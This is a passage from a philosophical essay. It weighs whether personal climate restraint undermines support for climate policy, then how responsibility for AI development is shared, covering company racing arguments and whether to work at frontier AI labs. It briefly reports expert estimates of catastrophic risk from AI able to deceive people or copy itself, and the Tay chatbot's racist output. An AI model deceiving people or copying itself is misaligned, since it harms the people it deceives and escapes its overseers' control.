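We can estimate how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of a person's restraint. Suppose that restraint reduces the probability that she supports a climate law by *q*, that her support raises the law's chance of passing by *p*, and that the law would prevent *S* tonnes of emissions a year. Then

expected emissions added by crowding out = *q* × *p* × *S*.

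Suppose *p* is one in 60 million, the figure Freiman uses for the chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the law would save 1.5 tonnes a year for each of 300 million Americans. Then *S* is 450 million tonnes, and *p* times *S* is 7.5 tonnes. Someone who gives up burning a gallon of petrol every Sunday saves about 0.46 tonnes a year. Crowding out would cancel this saving if it made her about six percentage points less likely to support the law, because six per cent of 7.5 tonnes is 0.45.

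Her restraint would therefore be counterproductive if the effect were fifteen percentage points, as in the first carbon tax experiment, but not if it were as small as in the 2019 meta-analysis. If about half of the population supports the law, the meta-analysis's effect of −0.01 standard deviations is a fall of roughly half a percentage point, which would add only 0.04 tonnes. The assumptions also favour the critics, since one presidential election rarely decides whether a law passes. However, some people influence politics through more than their vote, and a national campaign that praises small savings could reduce support among millions of people who save almost nothing.

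The calculation also supports Raimi's advice to concentrate on actions that do a lot of good. Someone who switches off a few lights saves so little that even a slight drop in their support for the law could outweigh the saving. A household that saves two tonnes a year would have to become 27 percentage points less likely to support the law before its restraint did more harm than good.

Laws can also influence private conduct. When England introduced a charge for plastic bags, people used fewer of them and became more willing to accept other charges on plastic. In an experiment with 2,600 people in Germany, Eßer measured demand for fuel under a carbon price and found that, on average, drawing attention to the price strengthened people's own motivation to use less, though in some groups it weakened it. These results give some reason to think that a well-designed law would encourage personal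 restraint, but they don't show that restraint makes such a law more likely to pass.

### Setting an example

Restraint could also help a policy by influencing other people. In experiments published in 2019, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked people to read about an imaginary climate expert. Participants who learned that he had a large carbon footprint found him much less credible, and they were less willing to save energy themselves and less supportive of the policies he recommended. He regained much of the lost credibility if he had since reduced his footprint.

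This evidence weakens Sinnott-Armstrong's suggestion that a person can campaign to outlaw Sunday drives while enjoying them. It also gives a factual basis to the charge of hypocrisy, which seemed logically unconvincing in an earlier section. The campaigner may be consistent, but she will persuade fewer people if they know she takes Sunday drives. The evidence applies less to people who never campaign, or whose audience doesn't know how they live. The participants also read a short description in which the footprint stood out, whereas a real audience may care more about whether a speaker shares its politics.

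Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues found a similar effect outside the laboratory in 2018. They studied a programme in which local volunteers encouraged residents of 58 American towns to install solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme recruited about 63 per cent more households than those who had not. The researchers didn't decide which volunteers would install panels, so those who did may have been more enthusiastic, or have lived in towns better suited to solar power. But the researchers also ran three randomised survey experiments with 1,805 participants, who were again more willing to follow an advocate who had acted on her own advice. They seemed to take the advocate's own panels as evidence that she believed in solar power.

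People also copy neighbours who aren't trying to persuade anybody. Bryan Bollinger and Kenneth Gillingham (2012) estimated that each additional solar installation in a California postal area raised the probability of another there by 0.78 percentage points. Imitation is hard to separate from other explanations, because neighbours tend to have similar incomes and hear from the same salespeople. Bollinger and Gillingham dealt with part of this problem by using the delay between a household's decision to buy panels and the day the panels went up.

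Imitation multiplies the good that a visible act does. If each act leads on average to *r* further acts, and each of those leads to *r* more, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*),

provided *r* is less than 1. If *r* is one-fifth, each act eventually produces 1.25 acts. A person who counts only her own savings would then underestimate their effect by a fifth.

Solar panels are unusually easy to copy because everyone on the street can see them and they can save their owner money. Few neighbours will notice a car that stays in the garage on Sunday, and those who do may not know why it is there. Imitation also isn't evidence of political support, since some people who install panels may go on to favour stricter climate laws while others may feel that they have done their share. The solar studies give some support to Jamieson's hope that green habits will spread without anyone calculating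 their effects, but mainly for habits that other people can see.

### Votes and laws

Nearly all the evidence on policy support consists of answers to survey questions. It is easy to tell a researcher that one supports a carbon tax, and people who say so may still vote against one after months of advertising about petrol prices. Someone whose enthusiasm falls slightly after she ticks a checklist may also still vote for the same party, because climate policy is only one of the things she cares about.

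Researchers can make survey answers more informative by attaching real consequences to them. *How to Increase Public Support for Carbon Pricing* (Woerner, Imai and colleagues, 2023) compared support for a carbon price under five ways of using the revenue, in a large representative sample of Germans whose decisions affected actual payments. The same method could test whether people who have just cut their own emissions are less willing to accept a carbon price they would really have to pay. Goto and Murakami (2026) have registered a study, *An Online Survey Experiment on Carbon Tax Acceptability and Carbon Disclosure*, that compares what people say about climate policies with the choices they make.

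A decisive study would change what people do, instead of reminding them of what they have done, and then observe how they vote. In the year before a referendum on a carbon tax, researchers could choose towns at random and help residents drive less, for example with free public transport. In some towns, a campaign would say that individuals can solve climate change by driving less. In others, it would say that driving less is worthwhile but that only a law can cut emissions enough. A third group of towns would get the same help but no message, which would separate the effect of restraint from the effect of talking about it. The researchers would compare fuel sales, turnout and the share of votes for the tax with those in towns where they did nothing.

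The study would have to be very large. A simple experiment on individuals needs about 400 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 40 per cent, and about 157,000 per group to detect a fall of half a percentage point. An experiment on towns would need even more people, because people in the same town tend to vote alike. This is one reason the existing surveys can't rule out a small amount of crowding out, or a small benefit.

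Even a referendum would measure only part of the effect on laws. Legislators decide most climate policy, and they respond to organised groups as well as to ordinary voters. If people who change their habits are more likely to join and fund such groups, restraint could help a law to pass without changing the average answer in a survey. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years, recording their donations, memberships and letters to politicians as well as their emissions.

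## How responsibility for AI development might be divided

Artificial intelligence is also the work of many people, most of whom have little say in its direction. Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, ask how far citizens and consumers are responsible for guiding its development in a beneficial, safe and democratic direction. Should a consumer avoid applications that sell her data to questionable businesses? Should a citizen find out whether the police use biased AI, and protest if they do? These questions are about forward-looking responsibility. Persson and Hedlund set aside the separate question of whom to blame or fine when a machine goes wrong.

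Their paper, which appeared in print in 2022, was part of a research project that ran from 2019 to 2023. According to Lund University's *How will different distributions of responsibility affect the long-term development*, the project looked at how different ways of dividing responsibility would affect safety, democracy and the promotion of AI development. Some people would not accept promoting AI development as a goal, because they think AI would be safer if it developed more slowly.

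### Five principles from climate ethics

Persson and Hedlund take five principles that people use to divide responsibility for climate change and ask what each would imply for AI. They don't try to show which is best.

Dividing responsibility by effectiveness means giving it to whoever will get the best results. That points to big companies, influential international organisations and the governments of rich and powerful countries. It also suggests that some individuals should have much more responsibility than others. But Persson and Hedlund add that no division will work if the people it burdens think it grossly unfair, so even someone who cares only about results has to consider fairness. They say they don't know whether it might be most effective to leave individuals out altogether, and environmental ethicists disagree about the same question. The experiments on crowding out in the last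 section tested support for carbon taxes and similar policies, so they don't show whether asking people to choose their chatbots carefully would weaken support for AI laws.

Equality could mean that everyone has the same amount of responsibility. Persson and Hedlund think this is unachievable because people differ so much in knowledge, money and power, though governments could get closer to it by reducing those differences. Equality could also mean dividing responsibility in whatever way spreads the risks and benefits of AI most evenly. They expect this to require involving more kinds of people in decisions about AI, so that the decisions reflect more perspectives.

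In climate ethics, desert usually means that whoever caused a problem should fix it. Persson and Hedlund are concerned with AI's future, so they apply the principle to people who are creating risks or the potential for benefits. Companies and governments then have more responsibility than most individuals, and people who work with AI have more than people who don't. They leave open whether an AI engineer also has more responsibility than her neighbours when she shops or votes. Oddly, responsibility becomes a burden for people who create risks and a kind of reward for people who create benefits, and both end up with more power over AI. Persson and Hedlund acknowledge that this conflicts with equality, because these people already have a lot of influence.

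Persson and Hedlund interpret need as vulnerability to the effects of AI. Climate ethicists often argue that poor countries should pay less towards cutting emissions because they already have heavier burdens. Persson and Hedlund are wary of applying this argument to AI. They think vulnerable people who were excused from responsibility would probably also lose influence, and that others might even use the exemption as a pretext for shutting them out.

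Ability limits all the other principles, since nobody can have a duty to do what she can't do, but abilities can grow. If there is good reason for some group to have more responsibility, Persson and Hedlund think its members should acquire the knowledge they need and everyone who is able should help them. The relevant knowledge includes ethics and political science as well as computing. They even suggest that, once we agree that a task needs doing, everyone should help as far as she is able, though we have to weigh the importance of the task against the burden on her.

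Much of this depends on Persson and Hedlund's claim that responsibility must come with matching influence. In their example, it would be irrational, and unfair to the board, for an organisation to make its board responsible for the finances but forbid it to take financial decisions. They infer that giving vulnerable people more responsibility empowers them, because everyone else then has to allow them more influence.

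Persson and Hedlund's argument is convincing as a claim about what people owe each other, but less so as a prediction. BP encouraged people to calculate their carbon footprints without giving them a say in where it drilled. An AI company could likewise tell users that they are responsible for checking a chatbot's answers, while keeping all decisions about the chatbot's training to itself. By that argument, the company would then owe its users some say in those decisions, but nothing would force it to give them any. It would be safer to give vulnerable people influence first, for example through legal rights to object, and then ask them to use it well.

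### Where experts place responsibility

In later work, the same two researchers argue that people with technical expertise in AI have a greater responsibility than the rest of us for harmful side effects they could foresee, even when the technology works as intended. For example, a recommendation algorithm that shows people more of what they already like may keep them on a website longer, but it may also leave them with such different pictures of the world that democratic debate becomes harder. An expert can't excuse herself by saying she didn't think of this. She should make a reasonable effort to find out about such effects, even if her employer hasn't asked her to. A single programmer may see too little of the whole system to do so, in which case the responsibility falls on the profession collectively. But the researchers don't want experts to decide which values to build into AI, and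 they recognise that more responsibility could add to the influence experts already have.

Some evidence suggests that programmers see their jobs more narrowly. According to *This is Just a Prototype*, an interview study from 2020, developers in start-up-like settings felt responsible mainly for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. Some also had ethical worries, but thought these were irrelevant during development and did nothing about them. The developers interviewed were not building the most capable models, and attitudes may have changed since.

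Hedlund and Persson (2025), in *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, interviewed people with influence over AI at research institutes, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. They asked how these people thought about dividing responsibility for AI development, with safety and democracy in mind. The answers differed, but the interviewees saw influence as an important basis for responsibility, and several thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would involve. Since they had influence themselves, this meant placing some of the responsibility on people in their own position. These qualitative interviews show how some insiders reason, but not how common each view is.

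Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) got a more definite answer from a much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 AI experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts judged that AI users and the general public are the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This result follows partly from the study's definition of responsibility, which includes an actor's capability and causal influence as well as its obligations, so powerful actors were likely to rank highest.

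Researchers who write about AI's environmental footprint also hold developers responsible most often. *The ethics in sustainable AI*, a review of 92 papers, counts 127 statements about who should take responsibility for the footprint. Of these, 73 name developers, 22 name engineering researchers and 17 name policymakers. Only six papers name users. This is almost the reverse of BP's message about carbon footprints, although researchers in a technical field may focus on developers simply because developers are their most likely readers.

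These findings are hard to combine because "responsibility" can mean a duty, a task or liability for damage. Porter, Ryan and Morgan warn in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025) that discussions of where responsibility for AI lies will be unfocused at best and misguided at worst if the term's meaning is unclear.

### The problem of many hands

Even when everyone agrees that developers are responsible, it may be hard to say which ones. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done by computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to modern AI. One barrier is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of attributing responsibility for an outcome that many people helped to cause. The other three are that developers can treat errors as unavoidable "bugs",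 people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies can own software while disclaiming liability for it in their terms of service.

Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Nissenbaum held that a person is to blame for a harm if her faulty action caused it. Fault and causation are both hard to establish when many people build a system. Suppose one team collects a bank's past lending decisions, a second trains a model on them, a manager tells both to hurry, and the bank installs the model with little checking. The model then rejects reliable borrowers from one part of town. Each person did roughly what the job seemed to require, and nobody could see the whole problem.

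This case differs from Drops of Water, where a single pint seems to change nothing, because the bank's model might have done no harm if any one of these people had acted differently. Each act may therefore have been necessary for the harm, which is enough to make it a cause even by Sinnott-Armstrong's test. The problem of many hands makes it hard to assign blame, because nobody knew enough or each person expected someone else to check. But it gives a programmer no reason to think her own care is useless, and that care may be very useful in a chain of people who could each have caught a mistake.

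People in such a chain can also blame each other. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) give the example of weapons technology, where manufacturers usually claim that the end user is responsible, while military commanders may blame the weapon's limitations or a malfunction.

Some philosophers call responsibility for AI "distributed", but as *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* observes, this doesn't tell us how to distribute it. The paper discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after exchanges with users led it to produce racist and misogynistic comments. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues hold the designers, developers and people who decided to release Tay mainly responsible, rather than the Twitter users. It isn't obvious why users who fed the chatbot abuse should be much less responsible.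 One answer is that they are no less to blame for what they wrote, but only Microsoft could have tested Tay more thoroughly beforehand or switched it off.

A company or a government can reduce the problem by setting rules in advance for who must answer for what, to whom and in what circumstances. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can demand explanations and perhaps impose sanctions. The rules can make a senior officer answerable for a harm she did not directly cause, so that she has a reason to look for problems before the system goes into use.

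Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that everyone shares the earlier task of noticing problems, discussing them and making sure that someone takes on the job of solving them. She combines Young's account of structural injustice with the work of Karl-Otto Apel, who held that all people are jointly responsible for this task. This gives people outside the industry something to do even if they can't change a model themselves. But if everyone is responsible for making sure that someone acts, each person can leave that to the others, and the problem of many hands returns. Apel's idea works best where people can bring the problems they notice to bodies such as parliaments or regulators.

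### How AI development differs from climate change

Persson and Hedlund borrow principles from climate ethics for dividing responsibility, but they spend little time on whether a single contribution to AI development works the same way as a single contribution to climate change. In several respects it doesn't, at least for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models of their time.

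| Feature | Climate change | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contributors | Billions of people | A small number of companies with thousands of employees, plus investors, suppliers and a very large number of users |
| Size of one contribution | Usually tiny, and a tonne from one person does the same as a tonne from another | Tiny for most users, but possibly large for a leading researcher or an executive |
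| Ease of replacement | Partial, through fuel prices and emissions caps | Rival companies and other job applicants may do similar work, though not always in the same way |
| How the harm grows | Roughly in proportion to total emissions, with some thresholds | Gradually for some harms, such as false information, but perhaps suddenly for others |
| Dispute about harm and benefit | Little dispute that emissions together do harm | Wide disagreement about the size of the risks and whether the benefits outweigh them |

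The first two features make the inefficacy objection harder to sustain for AI. If 25,000 people did all the work of developing the most capable models, their average share of that work would be 80,000 times as large as the share of the world's greenhouse gas that Nolt assigned to an average American. This doesn't prove that any particular engineer matters, because a person's share of a result is not the same as the difference she makes to it, as Parfit's trapped miners show. But it is less plausible for AI than for climate change that everyone's influence is negligible, since a few executives can decide not to release a model and nobody has similar control over the world's emissions.

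Thresholds may also work differently. The survey by Saeri and colleagues covers the risk of AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons, deceiving people or copying itself. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from such AI over the five years to late 2030 was 21.5 per cent, assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage.

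Some of these capabilities might appear suddenly from one model to the next. The shopper in Kagan's chicken example doesn't know how close the butcher is to ordering another crate, so she has to go by the average effect of a purchase. An AI company can test its model for a dangerous capability before releasing it. If the tests are reliable, the expected harm of one release may be close to zero and that of the next very large, so the average is a poor guide to either. If they aren't reliable, the company has to go by the average as the shopper does, but the possible harm is much greater.

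The last row of the table matters most for anyone deciding whether to hold back. Even philosophers who defend the Sunday drive agree that all the driving together does harm, and the most a driver loses by staying at home is an afternoon's pleasure. Whether AI development as a whole will do more harm than good is disputed, even among people who agree about much else. Persson and Hedlund decline to guess, because they think the answer depends largely on decisions people have yet to make. The experts in the 2026 survey gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm if nothing changed, and five of them more than 10 per cent even with practical safeguards. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts rated only risks, so the figures don't show whether they expected the benefits to outweigh the harms.

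Suppose that slowing AI down for a year would do an amount of good *G* if AI is as dangerous as the pessimists think, and would cost an amount *L* in delayed benefits if it isn't. If *q* is the probability that the pessimists are right, then

expected benefit of slowing down = *q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *L*.

This is above zero when *q* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the possible good and the possible loss are equal, a person needs to be more than half sure that the pessimists are right. If *G* is nine times *L*, a probability of just over one in ten is enough. Two people can therefore agree about how likely a disaster is and still disagree about slowing down, because one of them expects much more from new medicines or faster economic growth. A person can decide to give up a Sunday drive without making this kind of comparison.

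### When a company says that a rival would do it anyway

An AI company can make much the same argument as George, the chemist who thinks that someone else will do the weapons research if he refuses. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of increasingly capable AI, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and would no longer pause unilaterally without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

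This is a claim that the rivals would do worse. If they would do the same, Anthropic's staying in the race would make no difference, and the company could take no credit for being careful. So the argument depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, or making them safer, which the company has an obvious interest in believing.

The condition about a lead makes sense if the danger depends mainly on when the first dangerous model arrives. Suppose one company would build it in January and its nearest rival in July. The leader could spend four months on better safeguards and still finish first. If it stopped for good, the dangerous model would arrive six months later. A company level with its rival could not pause and still finish first, and stopping for good would not delay the model.

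But the danger may also come from each company separately. Suppose that five companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 per cent.

If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 per cent. Stopping therefore does some good even if the company was never in the lead. A company that continues could argue that its example makes the other four more careful. But to offset the risk it adds, it would have to lower each rival's chance of causing a disaster from 2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a company needs a considerable effect on its rivals for the argument to succeed.

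Critics can also reply that the pledge now lapses when it would be most useful. A company with a comfortable lead can easily be careful, but the temptation to take less care is strongest when a rival is close.

Each company also adds to the pressure that the others cite as their reason for continuing. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated competition between AI developers and between states as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. If an AI company slows down, its rivals might undo some of the benefit by trying to overtake it, as in leakage, but they might also feel able to take more care themselves. Their response probably depends on how close they are to the company and whether they expect the slowdown to last.

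If every company refuses to pause because the others won't, each may be right about the others, but only because they all reason in the same way. Young's clothing manufacturers are in the same position. This doesn't mean that one company must stop alone, whatever the consequences. But a company that wants to pause, and is held back only by its rivals, can promise to pause if they do, accept outside checks on whether it keeps its word, and support a law that would bind them all. The company gives up very little by making this promise if the others refuse. If a company lobbies against such a law while insisting that competition leaves it no choice, we have good reason to doubt that competition is the only thing stopping it.

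## Whether it matters who takes a job building AI

People who work for an AI company can make the same excuse as the company. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have," though by calling it an excuse he suggested that it didn't console him much.

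Philosophers usually discuss this excuse through Bernard Williams's example of George, the chemist from the first section. In the version given in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, George has just finished his doctorate, and his poor health limits the work he can do. His wife has to take a job, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist who can get him the post isn't keen on chemical warfare either, but he says that the work will go on even if George refuses. The next candidate has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. In a passage quoted in *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, Williams says that utilitarianism implies that George should accept.

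As the first section explained, expected-harm reasoning gives George no reason to refuse if somebody else will certainly do the research. Venkatesh points out that even if the rival might turn the job down, George's need for the salary could help to outweigh the chance that refusing would leave the post empty.

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" also begins with a scientist who works on chemical weapons. Glover worried that the excuse in the title would permit too much. Someone is always willing to be a hired killer, or the chief torturer for the police in apartheid South Africa, so if the excuse works for the scientist, it seems to work for them too. Yet he thought that people who judge acts mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

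Glover, following David Lyons, argues that it doesn't help to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Lyons held that a proper description of an act includes everything that affects its results. So the scientist is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If every scientist in exactly that position accepted, the research would go ahead much as it would have anyway. Glover thinks that leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can lead to much worse results. For example, a country that ignored how its enemies would react might disarm alone and be destroyed.

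Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, whereas the next candidate probably isn't choosing work for its social value. Refusing may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among the scientist's colleagues, and it lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and working as slowly as he can without being fired would require constant pretence, which could spread to the rest of his life, and he might come to despise himself. Glover admits that these side effects won't always justify refusing. Bertrand Russell's refusal would have attracted attention, but an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting.

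### What George's reluctance shows

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, objects to the way this reasoning treats George's convictions. People build their lives around commitments to causes, institutions and other people. A utilitarian can count the distress George would feel at work, but Williams says that once George sees his opposition as just another source of distress, he has already conceded the argument. Utilitarianism requires him to give up an attitude at the centre of his life because other people's plans have made that the best option. Williams calls this an attack on his integrity, since it cuts him off from the convictions behind his actions. He concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case.

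Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, a soldier is about to shoot twenty villagers but will spare the rest if a traveller named Jim shoots one of them. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. He suggests it may matter that the people at risk are standing in front of Jim, rather than being hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. Most possible victims of advanced AI are more like the victims of George's research than like the villagers.

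Williams gives a good explanation of why George may refuse the job even if refusing prevents nothing. But it works only because George already opposes chemical weapons, and a chemist who had never minded them could take the job with his integrity intact. A commitment can also be a reason to take a job. Williams lists "a career, one's own genius, or the pursuit of danger" among the things people commit themselves to, and an engineer who has dreamed since childhood of building thinking machines could say that asking her to stop attacks her integrity too.

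Kutz's account of complicity doesn't depend on what a person already cared about. It fits a laboratory better than a road full of drivers, because colleagues share a project. If the laboratory's weapons kill people, George can say "we did it", even if someone else would have taken the job in his place. But as the example of the ruined flower bed showed, being accountable for a result doesn't by itself prove that a person should have acted differently.

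### The sum for one worker

Most employers can't replace a worker as reliably as George's can, so we need to know what happens on average when someone refuses. Let *w* be the harm her work would do in a year and *r* the harm that a replacement's work would do. Let *f* be the amount by which employment in the field falls when one willing worker drops out. If she refuses, the field gets only 1 − *f* of a replacement on average, so

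harm prevented by refusing = *w* − (1 − *f*) × *r* = (*w* − *r*) + (*f* × *r*).

The part in the first brackets is the difference between her work and the replacement's. The rest is the effect of having one fewer person willing to do the job. George is certain to be replaced, so *f* is zero. His replacement is keener than he is, so *w* − *r* is negative, and his refusal makes things worse.

The method that gave the leakage for petrol also gives a value for *f*. When one worker drops out, wages rise slightly, so employers cut some jobs and more people become willing to work. The result is

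fall in employment per refusal = demand elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

The petrol formula had the supply elasticity in the numerator because a buyer was leaving the market, whereas here the person leaving is a seller of labour.

If the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the supply elasticity is 1.5, employment falls by a quarter of a job on average, as some posts stay vacant for longer and some managers hire one person fewer. Suppose a typical engineer's work does 100 units of harm a year, and our engineer's would do 110 because she would get a little more done. Her refusal prevents the 10 extra units and a quarter of the typical 100, for a total of 35, about a third of the harm she would have done.

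That is much more than nothing, and *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024) gives reasons to think it could be higher. It is a guide by 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good with their careers. The guide says the replacement argument "isn't that strong". A company that offers someone a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent.

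The answer is different for a specialist with scarce skills. Suppose that only a few people can do her work and higher pay attracts hardly any more, so the supply elasticity is 0.1. If the demand elasticity is still 0.5, her refusal removes five-sixths of a job. If her work would cause 1,000 units of harm and her replacement's would cause 700, refusing prevents 300 + 583 = 883 units. However, a company that badly needs her skill may hire somebody at almost any wage, so the demand elasticity could also be 0.1. In that case, her refusal removes half a job and prevents 650 units.

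These elasticities are invented, and the real ones probably change over time. High wages attract students to the field, so a specialist who is hard to replace this year may be easier to replace in five years. A company could also spend the wages it saves on more computing power. The calculation also leaves out the effects on other jobs. If the replacement comes from a hospital's software team, the hospital loses a programmer, though it may gain one if the person who refused goes to work there.

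Whatever the exact figures, refusals add up without coordination as long as *f* is above zero. If each refusal removes a quarter of a job, a thousand refusals reduce the workforce by about 250. So an engineer in this market can't say, as George can, that refusing would achieve something only if everyone else refused too.

### Joining to make the work safer

Some people take jobs at AI companies to reduce the danger, and for them the same calculation measures a benefit. Suppose a safety researcher would prevent 50 units of harm a year, her replacement would prevent 40, and *f* is a quarter. By joining, she prevents 50 − (1 − ¼) × 40 = 20 more units a year than if she had stayed away. Her joining does less good because someone else might have done the job, just as the engineer's joining does less harm.

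80,000 Hours thinks some people could do more good at a frontier AI company than anywhere else. It recommends jobs in safety research, designing safety policies and protecting models from theft, partly because insiders have better access to the most capable models. But it says the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and bring more powerful AI closer. It advises people to avoid jobs in marketing, fundraising or making models more capable unless they have great trust in the company's leaders.

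The line between these jobs isn't always clear. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers, partly to make models easier to control. The method also made models more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field. Whether speeding up is always harmful is disputed. 80,000 Hours mentions that a slowdown now might let computing power pile up, making later progress faster and more dangerous.

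In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why he took a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He says working there "might be the best way I can help" the world handle advanced AI. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but that this doesn't settle whether he should work there, since a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. He accepts that, as a first approximation, employees should expect to strengthen whatever their employer is doing.

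Carlsmith concedes an unusual amount in the essay. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and he thinks a wiser world would not yet allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence. In his view, the only good justification for trying is that someone else may build it otherwise. This is George's argument again, and Carlsmith knows how easily people abuse it. His example is someone who says that others will build it anyway but really wants to be part of the action.

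Other people defend taking jobs that make models more capable, because they think a worried engineer is better than an indifferent one. In an online discussion among effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, says that if such teams exist, it would be better for people who care about safety to staff them. But an engineer does less harm by joining only if *w* is smaller than (1 − *f*) × *r*, and this condition is hardest to meet for the people who are hardest to replace. If *f* is a quarter, her work must do more than a quarter less harm than her replacement's would. If she is the specialist for whom *f* is five-sixths, it must do more than five-sixths less.

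Engineers who worry about AI also aren't necessarily more careful. Another participant in the discussion describes meeting an Anthropic developer at a party who worked on capabilities and put the chance of doom at 50 per cent, but seemed to have given little thought to safety. This is one anecdote, but it shows why the difference between *w* and *r* needs evidence.

Complicity is a different problem. A safety researcher shares her colleagues' project to a large extent, because her research helps the company sell its models and build the next ones. If one of those models causes a disaster, she can't claim to have had nothing to do with it. Carlsmith says that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. A defender of joining can accept that the researcher is accountable and argue that this is worth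 bearing because of the harm she prevents, but the argument then depends on her actually preventing it.

### Refusing because the enterprise is wrong

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no AI company has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, even if she resists the pressure to conform. If the company does discover something important about safety, a binding agreement may prevent her from taking it elsewhere. The essay calls the companies' work "net irresponsible" because nobody knows how capable a model must be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

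This seriously challenges the hope of doing good from inside, but it also creates a problem for the case for refusing. If one extra safety researcher makes little difference, one extra engineer may make little difference too. According to the essay, the leading companies spend most of their resources on making models more capable. That explains why most jobs there contribute to harm, but not why one person's contribution should matter more when it is harmful. To condemn the engineer even if her effect is small, one needs a reason like complicity. 80,000 Hours makes a similar appeal when it says there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would get done anyway.

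A person might also refuse because she wants everyone who thinks like her to refuse. Carlsmith considers a version of this argument for companies, that the race to build AI is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side should do what it wants all of them to do. He replies that some competitors intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice doesn't indicate what they will choose. This resembles Lyons's point that an honest description of an act includes what other people will do. Carlsmith's reply is less convincing for engineers than for companies, because an engineer's refusal can shrink the workforce a little even when many others go ahead.

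One reader said the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same considerations differently. The treaty suggestion deserves more attention than the charge of inconsistency, because a talented person deciding whether to join should consider what else they could do. Carlsmith supports a coordinated halt, but he doesn't want everyone to work only on that, because the purpose of a halt would be to give researchers time to make AI safe.

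Critics who think AI work is wrong often want other people to disapprove of it too, and some would like it to carry the same stigma as a job with a tobacco company. Eevee asked effective altruists not to pass judgment on people who do safety work at AI companies. Oliver Habryka replied that a person's standing in the movement should depend partly on their job, and told those who make models more capable, "I will respect you less if you work in this field". He reacts differently to safety work, but he warned that a company can attract well-meaning people by calling a job safety work when it mainly brings in money. Another participant thought that keeping quiet would be like letting someone drive home drunk.

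Stigma could achieve more than one person's refusal because it deters many people at once. It is an organised version of Glover's hope that a scientist's refusal will lower the standing of weapons research. But it probably deters the conscientious first. Suppose it keeps out ten worried engineers who would each have done 100 units of harm, or 1,000 in total. If *f* is a quarter, companies find 7.5 replacements on average, so the stigma backfires if each replacement does more than about 133 units. Stigma works best if it reduces the number of willing workers without leaving a much more careless group. Habryka's distinction between safety work and other work helps here, provided the labels are accurate.

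Refusing a job at an AI company looks good by the standard of complicity, because the person takes no part in what the company builds. It also seems less suspect than joining, because it usually means giving up a large salary. But refusal can be self-serving too. Someone whose friends all despise AI companies gains their approval by turning down an offer, and someone who was never going to get an offer doesn't sacrifice a salary by refusing to work there.

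### Joining on stated conditions

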